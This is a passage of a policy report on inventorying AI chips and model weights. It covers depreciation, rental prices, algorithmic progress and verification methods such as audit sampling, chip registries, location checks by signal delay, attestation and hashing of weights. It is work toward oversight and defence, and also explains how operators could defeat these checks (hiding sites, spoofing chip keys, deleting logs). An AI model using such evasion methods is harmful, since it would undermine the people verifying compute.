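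Other developers may prefer to delete old weights, or a regulator may want them to delete a dangerous version. They can wipe the disks they know about. If the copies were encrypted, they can also destroy the key, which makes all of them unreadable, including forgotten ones. But neither step affects an unencrypted copy on a laptop or in a thief's possession. Nobody can show that no copy survives, and even confirming that the known copies are gone is difficult.

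The inventory should therefore record deletion as a statement by the custodian, with the date, method and sites covered, and keep the entry and its hashes permanently. If a Heron file turns up on an old backup drive in 2031, an official can then match it to the version the developer said it had destroyed.

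## How chips and models lose value over time

The owner of the Ohio cluster could correctly measure its change in value since 2024 in four ways. Some of its H100s have broken. Its accountants have written the machines down to about two-thirds of their cost. Customers pay more for an hour on one of its chips than they did in January 2026, so by market price the chips have gained value this year. The cluster had half the capacity of the world's largest in 2024 and has less than a tenth now.

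People use "depreciation" to mean physical failure, accounting write-down, falling market price, or falling rank against newer equipment. An inventory has to keep these separate because a committee deciding whether to replace old clusters could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

### How often chips fail

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults stopped the job 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and faulty GPU memory another 72. At that rate, a cluster the size of Ohio's would have about 9,000 GPU and GPU memory faults a year, or one for every eleven chips (9%). Many of the chips work again after a restart or a repair, so the share lost each year is probably below 9%.

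*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers a longer period, two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research supercomputer with three kinds of Nvidia chip. Delta's GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas memory caused a third of the 220 GPU stops in Meta's run. This may be partly because the Delta study counted errors in logs, while Meta counted faults that halted training. The paper also projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% more machines than the work requires. At that rate, an operator who wanted 100,000 usable H100s at all times would have to install between 105,000 and 120,000.

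A custodian should report failures from its own repair logs, not the manufacturer's data sheet. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier studies in which real failure rates were substantially higher than vendors' specifications. It also describes a study by Kokolis and colleagues that covered two clusters over 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours, or about 17,000 chips running for a year. Even a dataset of that size can't show how H100s fail in old age, because Nvidia only began shipping them in late 2022.

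### What the accounts record

Companies usually depreciate servers by the straight-line method, which spreads the cost evenly over the years the owner expects to use them. At Epoch AI's rates, servers and networks account for about $3.8 billion of the Ohio cluster's cost. If the owner assumes a six-year life, it charges about $630 million a year against profit and values the equipment at $2.5 billion after two years. If it assumes a four-year life, it charges about $940 million a year and values the same equipment at $1.9 billion after two years.

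Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years, and Microsoft over two to six. In January 2025, Meta (2025) lengthened the estimated life of certain servers and network assets to five and a half years and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In the same month, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its equipment because AI technology was developing faster, which added $1.4 billion to its 2025 expenses. Microsoft last changed its server lives in fiscal 2023, according to Hudson Labs, which extracts figures from company filings.

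| Company | Accounts for | Life of servers and network equipment | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 5 to 6 years | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | Generally 6 years | Servers raised from 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
| Meta | 2025 | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |

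All four companies put AI accelerators in the same category as ordinary servers, so no one can tell what life they expect for the H100 alone. The sums are large enough that small changes in expected life matter. The four companies together held $1.46 trillion of property and equipment at the end of June 2026, according to Singh's *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*. Meta's longer expected lives for its equipment added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

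### Are the useful lives too long?

In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". The worry is that each new generation of chips does so much more work for the same electricity that the old ones stop being worth running. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares the cloud companies with Bitcoin miners, who wrote off their machines over five years even though their economic life was about 16 months.

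The comparison with Bitcoin mining is weaker than it looks, because the Bitcoin network pays all miners together a fixed number of new coins a day, so every faster machine takes income from the slower ones. Spending on AI computing has no fixed total. If demand grows faster than the supply of chips, old and new chips can both earn money. The dispute is therefore mostly about demand in 2029 and 2030, and an audit of today's accounts cannot settle it.

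Cooper (2026) is not persuaded that the useful-life estimates are unreasonable (*Hyperscaler depreciation*). Accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can correctly assign different lives to the same chip. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the difference in the yearly charge. A company that overestimates useful life must later record higher charges or a loss on equipment it retires early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such costs when it shortened its useful-life estimates.

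Cooper's own concern is that American rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of a large asset over separate lives, so the early charges on a data centre may be too low even if the average life is reasonable. The lives of those parts can differ widely. CFO Dive reports that from fiscal 2027 Microsoft will depreciate data centres and offices over 25 years, up from 15, while its servers stay at two to six years.

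The same gap would affect AI Arsenal. A hardened building that lasts 25 years would outlive its first chips and probably two or three sets of replacements. At Epoch AI's usual proportions, chips, servers and networks would take about $20 billion of the $29.5 billion request. Each replacement would cost the Department roughly that much again at today's prices.

An inventory could supply evidence that both sides of the dispute lack. If custodians report when they bought and retired each batch of chips, officials can calculate how long each chip model stays in service.

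### Rental prices in 2026

H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, then fell by well over half as supply grew. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers before late 2025 expected rents to keep falling, and financial analysts criticised companies that depreciated their chips over six years. The market then tightened, and H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August, according to figures from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. SemiAnalysis found that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose 40% from their October 2025 low. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a specialist AI cloud company, raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October.

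These prices differ because a list price, a one-year contract and an hour on the open market are different products. Accounts of a single dataset can also disagree. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rents collected by Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that they had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article, gives 54% and 143%, which appear to be how far rents stood above a straight-line decline to zero over six years. Anyone who reports a rent to a legislature should give the kind of contract, the date and the baseline for any comparison.

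World Journal treats the rising rents as a point against Burry. The rents show that the chips still had value in their third or fourth year, but they are weaker evidence about the sixth, since a shortage can end. The A100 is better evidence about the sixth year, because Nvidia launched it in 2020 and its rent also rose in 2026.

In October a Chinese provider offered a five-year lease on 128 H100 servers at 84,000 yuan a month each, or about 14.6 yuan (roughly $2) per GPU-hour, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Those servers would have to run until 2031. But no customer had signed, and a one-year lease elsewhere in China cost slightly more per month, so customers were not paying extra to secure H100s for longer.

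Rental prices matter to a legislature mainly because they show what the government would pay for computing capacity if it didn't own the chips. In the Ohio example, the Department of War rents 25,000 chips, and a rise of $1 per chip per hour would add $219 million a year to its bill at the next renewal. If the Department instead owned 25,000 H100s that its accountants had fully written off, and it scrapped them, it would have to rent the same capacity at the market price or do without it.

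### Rank against the newest clusters

A cluster can work perfectly and still fall behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or about 2.5-fold a year. Owners bought 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. If that continues, the share of the leader's capacity that an unchanged cluster has after *n* years is:

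*Share of the leader = 1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ*

| Years since purchase | Share of the leading cluster | Speed of one chip against the newest | Book value, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 83% |
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 67% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 24% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 15% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 6% | 0% |

After two years, a cluster that began level with the leader has 16% of the leader's capacity, while its owner still carries it at 67% of cost. This gap alone doesn't show that the accounts are wrong, because about half of the relative decline comes from somebody else buying more chips, which doesn't reduce what the owner's chips can earn. The third column is the fairer comparison with book value, but book value still falls much more slowly than the figures in that column.

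Growth has stayed fairly close to the trend since the researchers measured it. They credited Colossus with 200,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. If the original chips are counted as H100s, the leading site grew about 5.6-fold in roughly two years, compared with 6.25-fold on the trend. However, the dataset behind the trend covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so it could have missed a large undisclosed cluster.

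When used to run models, an old chip can fall behind newer ones faster than its peak throughput would suggest. SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier work as the H100's generation did a year earlier. A B200 has only 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed, so most of that gain must come from memory, networks and software. H100 rental prices still rose, because customers could not get enough chips of either generation.

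### Better algorithms work in the other direction

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a cluster can train better models each year without any new chips. Estimates of the gain vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
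| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | The same period, small models | At most 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | The same period, frontier scale | 2.2-fold |
| Amodei (2025) | Personal judgement | About 4-fold |

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested improvements more directly by removing them individually from small models and measuring how much worse training became. The improvements they tested, together with others in the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain over 11 years. For large models, they estimated a gain of almost 7,000-fold, mainly because the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's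 language models, over its predecessor grows with model size. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has close knowledge of recent work but published no measurement with his figure.

The Ohio cluster would need about 70 days to perform the 2.1 × 10^26 operations for training Heron if every chip ran at 35% of its peak speed. Two years later, the same cluster could train an equally good model in 31 days if training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, or in a little over four days if it improved 4-fold a year.

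One objection to counting compute at all is that a chip count is a poor measure of what its holder can do if nobody knows whether a job takes four days or a month. The objection is right about fixed legal thresholds. After two years, a model as good as Heron would need between 1.3 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25 operations, so even at the top of that range its developer would fall below the 10^26 threshold in several of the laws and bills. A statute should let an agency revise that threshold, or add a test of what the model can do.

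The objection is much weaker as a reason not to count chips. Published methods are available to everyone, so the holder of the leading cluster gets the same improvement as the holder of one a sixth the size, and the gap between them remains. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, larger holders gain more. The number of chips also limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once, whatever method produced it. Officials can combine a chip count with the highest estimate of algorithmic progress to get an upper limit on what a holder could train, as long as nobody has a large secret advance.

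The ceiling is loose because the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of seven after two years. It also doesn't apply to a developer who distills someone else's model or steals the weights.

### Weights keep their ability and lose their rank

Model weights do not wear out. If a disk fails, a custodian with a second copy and a hash can restore the file exactly. Heron will answer questions as well in 2036 as it does today, but how it compares with other models will change.

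The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure that. Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score by estimating each test's difficulty together with each model's ability, so models that took different tests can be compared. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. At that pace, if Heron matched the leading model at its release in March 2026, it would be 30 points behind by March 2028, one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

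A model loses much of its commercial value once customers can download an equally good one. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with lags of 5 to 22 months on individual benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch measured the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found an average of about three months. Some of the difference comes from the change in method, and some may be real progress by open developers.

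The lag also affects how much a theft would matter. If open models are three months behind, someone who steals Heron on its release day gets its capabilities three months early. But the lag in one dangerous skill can be much longer than the average across many tests, so officials would have to calculate it separately for each hazard.

### Why hazard need not follow price

Heron Cyber, the version with extra training in computer security, could lose nearly all its customers to better models and still be as useful to an attacker as on the day of its release, or even more useful. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, better prompts or extra fine-tuning. Most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost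 less than 1% of the original training. Anyone with the weights can apply techniques that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, since a model that needs 16 chips today may need far fewer in a few years.

Better defences reduce the hazard. Suppose the developer tests Heron Cyber on 100 practice attacks in 2026 and repeats the exercise in 2028:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
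|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $2 |
| Attacks completed with 2026 tools, against 2026 systems | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks completed with current tools, against 2026 systems | 20 | 45 |
| Attacks completed with current tools, against current systems | 20 | 12 |

The price has fallen by 90%. The weights haven't changed, but new tools have more than doubled what an attacker can do with them (middle rows). The last row is lower because defenders have fixed many of the flaws the model could exploit. A hospital that still runs its 2026 software gets no benefit from those fixes, so its relevant figure is 45.

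Hazards also fade at different speeds. A software company can distribute a fix within days of learning about a flaw, whereas a government might need years to develop and stockpile a vaccine, so a model that gives real help with biological weapons could stay hazardous long after its cyber skills are obsolete. For each hazard test, the inventory should therefore also name the tools the tester used and the defences the model faced.

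### Which measures to report together

No single score can do the work of these measures. For the H100 in 2026, a combined index would have set a rising rent against a falling rank and perhaps shown no change, which would have hidden both facts. A committee needs several figures, each for a different decision:

| Measure | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|
| Chips available on an average day, and chips lost for good since the last report | How many spares to fund |
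| Peak capacity, and share of the leading cluster | Who could train a frontier model |
| Current rent for the same chips | Whether to keep, buy or rent |
| Book value, with the assumed life | When the replacement bill will arrive |
| A model's distance from the leader on a named index | How far a developer has fallen behind |
| Whether an open model has matched it on each hazard test | What a theft would add |
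| Latest hazard results, with tools and defences | How strictly to protect the weights |

Most of these need little extra work from custodians, since the agency can work out rank and market rent from public data. Hazard tests take more work, so an agency could ask for them once a year for models above a hazard threshold, and sooner if a new technique greatly improves similar models.

### When an entry may leave the inventory

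A chip still works after its book value reaches zero, so a zero book value is a bad reason to remove it from the inventory. People also still buy old accelerators. The V100, which Nvidia released almost ten years ago, can still run some medium-sized language models, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that the version with 32 gigabytes of memory now sells at a premium of around $200. A custodian should therefore close a hardware entry only when it can show that the chips have been destroyed or when a new custodian has listed them. If it sells them to someone outside the reporting system, it should record the buyer and the destination in the entry.

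An inventory that removed clusters once they fell far enough behind the leader would keep the largest ones, which a legislature cares about most, but lose others that can still do large training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* included a system only if it had at least 1% of the leader's performance when it began operating. If an inventory applied the same test every year, a cluster that began level with the leader would drop out after about five years. The 100,000 H100s in Ohio, which started at half the leader's capacity, would drop out sooner, although they could still do 10^26 operations in 33 days and train a better model than they could in 2024.

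A fixed minimum avoids this but covers more small owners every year as chips get faster. The best compromise is probably to reduce the paperwork as a cluster falls in rank. Large clusters would need the full entry, while older or smaller ones would need only the chip model, count, site and custodian. Clusters below a fixed minimum, which the agency would review every two years, would not need an entry.

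A model's identifier, parents and hashes stay on record even after deletion, but the duty to report its sites and access can end if an open model already does as well on every hazard test, since stealing the old model would then give an attacker nothing new. The duty can also end if the model has stayed below the hazard threshold in two successive yearly tests with current tools. This second case needs more caution because a new technique could push the model back over the threshold after its owner has relaxed security. The custodian should keep the files somewhere it can secure again, and the agency should be able to reopen the entry.

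The agency, not the custodian, should approve each removal. Its yearly report should state how many entries it closed and why, so legislators can tell whether companies scrapped old chips, sold them abroad or dropped below a threshold.

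## Checking whether the report is true and complete

The operator of the Ohio cluster could mislead Congress by declaring 100,000 H100s when the building contains 90,000, or by describing every chip in Ohio correctly and leaving out a second campus in another state. An official can find the false count, a problem of accuracy, by comparing the entry with what is in the building. The missing campus is a problem of completeness, and because it has no entry to check, the official needs information that did not come from the operator. Most methods of checking an inventory detect one of these problems well and the other poorly.

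### What a random sample can find

Suppose the operator files 100,000 serial numbers and 2% of them are false. If an auditor checks 150 at random, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^150, or 4.8%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

*Chance of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − share false)^(number of checks)*

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
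|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | About 3,000 |

An auditor needs about as many checks for a list of a million entries as for a list of ten thousand. But 150 checks that find no errors show only that the share of false entries is probably below 2%. If the operator had secretly sold 100 of its 100,000 chips, the auditor would most likely miss it, and 100 H100s are enough to run six copies of Heron.

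The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole list. If a company lists 50 sites of equal size and one does not exist, an auditor who saves on travel by checking 30 chips at each of five sites will do 150 checks but have only a 10% chance of picking the false site.

Checking a sample of declared sites cannot uncover an undeclared one. The auditor could check all 100,000 serial numbers in Ohio and still know nothing about the second campus, because it isn't on the list.

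With a second, independent list, officials can at least estimate how many sites are missing. Suppose operators declare 200 sites, and electricity companies separately identify 150 AI data centres, of which 120 are also on the operators' list. The operators declared 80% of the sites the electricity companies found, so the 200 declared sites are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 250. The two lists together name 230 sites, so about 20 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more or less likely to be on the other, but an operator that hides a site from the government will probably try to hide it from the electricity company too. The true total could therefore be well above 250.

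### Sales, customs and purchase records

Chips come from a small number of manufacturers that know how many they have sold, so officials can calculate how many should exist:

*Expected stock = last year's stock + deliveries − exports − retirements*

If American custodians held 2 million chips last year, took delivery of 900,000, exported 150,000 and scrapped 50,000, they should now hold 2.7 million. If they declare only 2.62 million, the missing 80,000 could be in lorries and warehouses, in clusters too small to report, or on an undeclared campus nearly as large as the one in Ohio. Officials can narrow down the possibilities by asking each manufacturer for its customers' names and checking which customers' purchases don't match their declarations.

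Analyzing trade data is the cheapest test of completeness, because companies already keep the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware and rates this one as currently deployable. However, customs codes are coarse and cover integrated circuits of all kinds.

People who want to hide chips can buy them through other companies. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership structure behind one importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Trade totals can still help investigators spot a problem that is hidden in individual invoices. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, former White House official Chris McGuire notes that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia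 have imported far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. That is a reason to investigate, though some of those chips are in data centres that operate there openly.

Officials must also count chips using delivery records rather than licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, so a count based on licences would have wrongly placed all of them in China.

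Cloud companies' bills are the best records for checking the tenant and utilisation fields. Ansari notes that providers already log the type of accelerator, the chip-hours and the network bandwidth for each customer. However, each provider sees only its own customers, and there are no bills for companies that use their own chips.

### Serial numbers and a chip census

Comparing totals can miss errors that cancel out. If one custodian loses 500 chips and another lists 500 twice, the national total is still right. A registry that records each chip's serial number and current custodian lets officials match individual chips. A chip on a manufacturer's list but on no declaration is missing. A chip on two declarations is a duplicate, and one on a declaration but on no manufacturer's list is counterfeit or has a false number.

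Registering new chips is fairly easy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Registering the millions of chips already in use is harder because no central body has tracked them.

Their low-technology plan amounts to a chip census. Governments would report where their AI data centres are, staff would identify and count the chips inside, a registry would record the results, and inspectors would check a random sample. In the United States, every custodian above a minimum size could file its chips' serial numbers on one date, while manufacturers filed the serial numbers of every chip they had shipped. After that, custodians would only have to report changes. Because a few companies own so many of the chips, a census could cover a large share of them quickly, but tracing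 chips that had passed through several resellers would take much longer.

Someone could defeat a registry by copying a serial number onto another chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between it and other chips of the same model. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work on a million chips after five years of wear.

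A registry would also make evidence from outside the reports more useful. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 of the recent B300 model, through unprotected monitoring pages at internet addresses in China. The pages gave each device's unique identifier, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, so the addresses alone don't prove smuggling. With a registry, an official could have used the identifiers to look up each B300's last registered custodian and ask where the device was.

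### Site visits

On-site inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers from a random sample and see whether the machines are running. At ten minutes a chip, two people could check 150 chips in Ohio in under two days. They should read the numbers from the hardware, since the operator controls the software that reports them. Ansari rates inspection as currently deployable, and the main obstacle is the labour it takes.

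The simplest deception is to move things before the inspectors arrive. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows for "periodic on-site audits or inventories" of exported chips, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that visits need to be random or at very short notice. An operator with advance warning could also bring in chips to make up for ones it has sold. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting neighbouring sites on the same day and comparing serial numbers.

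*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving inspections for high-risk exports because inspections are expensive. A cheaper method is a video tour in which the auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, though the operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to visit many sites. Avellar suggests accrediting private auditors to do more of the work, but no accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

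Site visits are a good way to check that a report is accurate, but they help only a little in checking that it is complete. Inspectors at a site in Ohio might notice an unlisted hall next door, but not a campus in another state.

### Location checks by signal delay

A chip can also help show where it is. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server.

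A server in Ohio could not receive a reply from a chip in Shanghai, more than 11,000 kilometres away, in less than 73 milliseconds. The chip's custodian could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Measurements from several servers narrow the chip's location to a region, which is precise enough to distinguish Ohio from Shanghai but probably not two campuses 20 kilometres apart.

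The weak point is that someone could extract the key from the chip and use a small computer in Ohio to answer for a chip that is now in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart say that Nvidia's H100 already contains a suitable key, but that it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprints partly to remove the need for a key. A June 2026 list of amendments from the House Armed Services Committee includes an assessment of technology that would instead use local physical evidence and environmental sensors to verify a device's claimed location.

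Cost estimates vary. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls a software version relatively cheap, and Ansari cites its estimate that a system with a few dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's researchers favour delay checks, with a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results, but they also warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. A companion analysis, summarised on CSET's *export controls* page, found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections.

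A chip has to be on a network to respond to a location check, which is a significant limitation for AI Arsenal. The Department of War plans to put its new clusters in hardened sites for its most sensitive work, and these may have no connection to the public internet. Cleared inspectors would have to check those in person. Chips in transit or in storage can't respond either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. A location check can therefore confirm the site field of an entry, but the tenant field needs other evidence.

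### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether advanced AI chips abroad have gone to a country of concern. Commerce could choose delay checks, audits or another mechanism, and would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version would also make chipmakers share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

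On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the whole package before the bill could become law.

The industry's position has been changing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

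Nvidia's actions since then make the account more plausible. The company had been developing software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software as an optional update for customers to install. In the week of Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

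This arrangement depends on Nvidia to check its own customers. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands, which would require something close to a registry.

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's requirement covers the Ohio cluster, because its chips have never left the United States. The two measures would help mainly with the part of an inventory that records American chips abroad.

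### Electricity and satellite images

Large clusters are hard to hide from the companies that supply their power. The Ohio campus has 145 megawatts of computing equipment, and a site that size needs a substation and cooling plant that are visible from above. An official has few ways to find an undeclared data centre, but one is to compare the electricity companies' largest customers with the declared sites and ask about any customer that isn't matched to one.

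Electricity use is a much less precise check on the number of chips. At the usual 60 to 80% of power capacity, 100,000 H100s would draw 87 to 116 megawatts before cooling. A reading of 116 megawatts could therefore come from 100,000 chips running at 80% or about 133,000 running at 60%, so an operator could leave about 33,000 chips out of its report without the reading looking wrong.

It is also difficult to tell what a site uses its power for. Ansari points out that climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much like AI training, and found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Training the public language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is a thousandth of what the Ohio cluster's computing equipment would use at full power, so nobody could pick out a run that small from the site's meter.

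Satellite analysts have a similar problem, because an AI data centre looks like any other data centre and can resemble an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret sites might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. They prefer to track the chips, since several sites with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 7 megawatts for its computing equipment. An operator could put the chips in an existing industrial building, or power them with its own generator so that the grid company wouldn't see the electricity use.

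The data are cheap for a government that can require utilities to supply them, and analysts can use them now for coarse detection.

### Signed reports from the hardware

Officials could verify a chip's identity using the chip itself instead of relying on the operator's description. Recent Nvidia accelerators can produce a signed statement of their identity and the software they started up with, and anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. This process, called attestation, would let an agency confirm thousands of model and serial numbers in an afternoon at almost no extra cost.

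Nvidia built the feature to protect cloud customers from one another, not to protect the government from the chip's owner. According to Ansari, an H100 also counts the operations it performs, but the owner may be able to alter the counts through the chip's firmware. Leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter that officials could trust, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. A faster option is to enclose existing chips and a small monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop this in one or two years, and that making and fitting the cases would take another year.

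Attestation is therefore good at catching honest mistakes today, but weak against an owner determined to deceive. It doesn't help show that the report is complete, because officials have to know about a chip before they can request an attestation from it.

### What a hash can prove about weights

On 31 March the developer of Heron files the hash of every version with the agency. In September an inspector chooses the 16-bit file of Heron Assistant and watches a computer calculate its hash again, which takes about 18 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. If the two hashes match, the file is identical to the one the developer had in March, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash when a modern hash function is used.

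This works only if the developer commits to the hash in advance. Otherwise, the developer could prepare a weaker model on the morning of the visit, calculate its hash and claim to have been using that model all along.

The developer can also commit to all 712 of Heron's files with a single code. A computer hashes each file, hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code is left. If the developer later adds, removes or changes a file, the final code no longer matches. To check one file against the final code, the inspector needs only ten other codes and doesn't have to see the rest of the files.

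A matching hash does not show that the file is the model customers use. To check that, the inspector would have to load the file and compare the model's answers with those of the public service. A matching hash also cannot show that no other copy exists, because the hash is the same whether there are 760 copies or 761.

### Access logs, re-runs and auditors

Evidence of copying comes from access logs, which record who opened the files, when, and how much data left the machine. A transfer of 2.1 terabytes from a server that normally sends out text is suspicious. But an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the log entry. A custodian can make this harder by sending a hash of each entry to an outside body as it is recorded, so that later changes can be detected. The logs cover only the machines that keep them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using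 a cluster's network traffic as raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources.

A verifier can test whether a developer trained a model as declared by re-running part of the workload. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data it used. The verifier repeats a stretch of training from one checkpoint and compares the result with what the developer recorded. Repeating one ten-thousandth of Heron's base training would take about 13 hours on 1,000 H100s. The two results won't match exactly, because small rounding differences build up, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, but not enough for a forged result to pass. Ansari says this technique still needs research. It also requires a data centre that both sides trust with the model's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

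Its most valuable use may be finding undeclared models, since a developer has to train a secret model somewhere. The Ohio cluster provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the operator can account for 200 million of them with records that verifiers have checked. At the speed the tenants' chips usually reach, the other 16 million could have supplied about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but only about an eighth of the operations used to train Heron's base model. An official can therefore report an upper limit on the size of any model secretly trained at declared clusters, even without knowing whether one exists. The limit does not apply to a stolen model, which the thief does not need to train.

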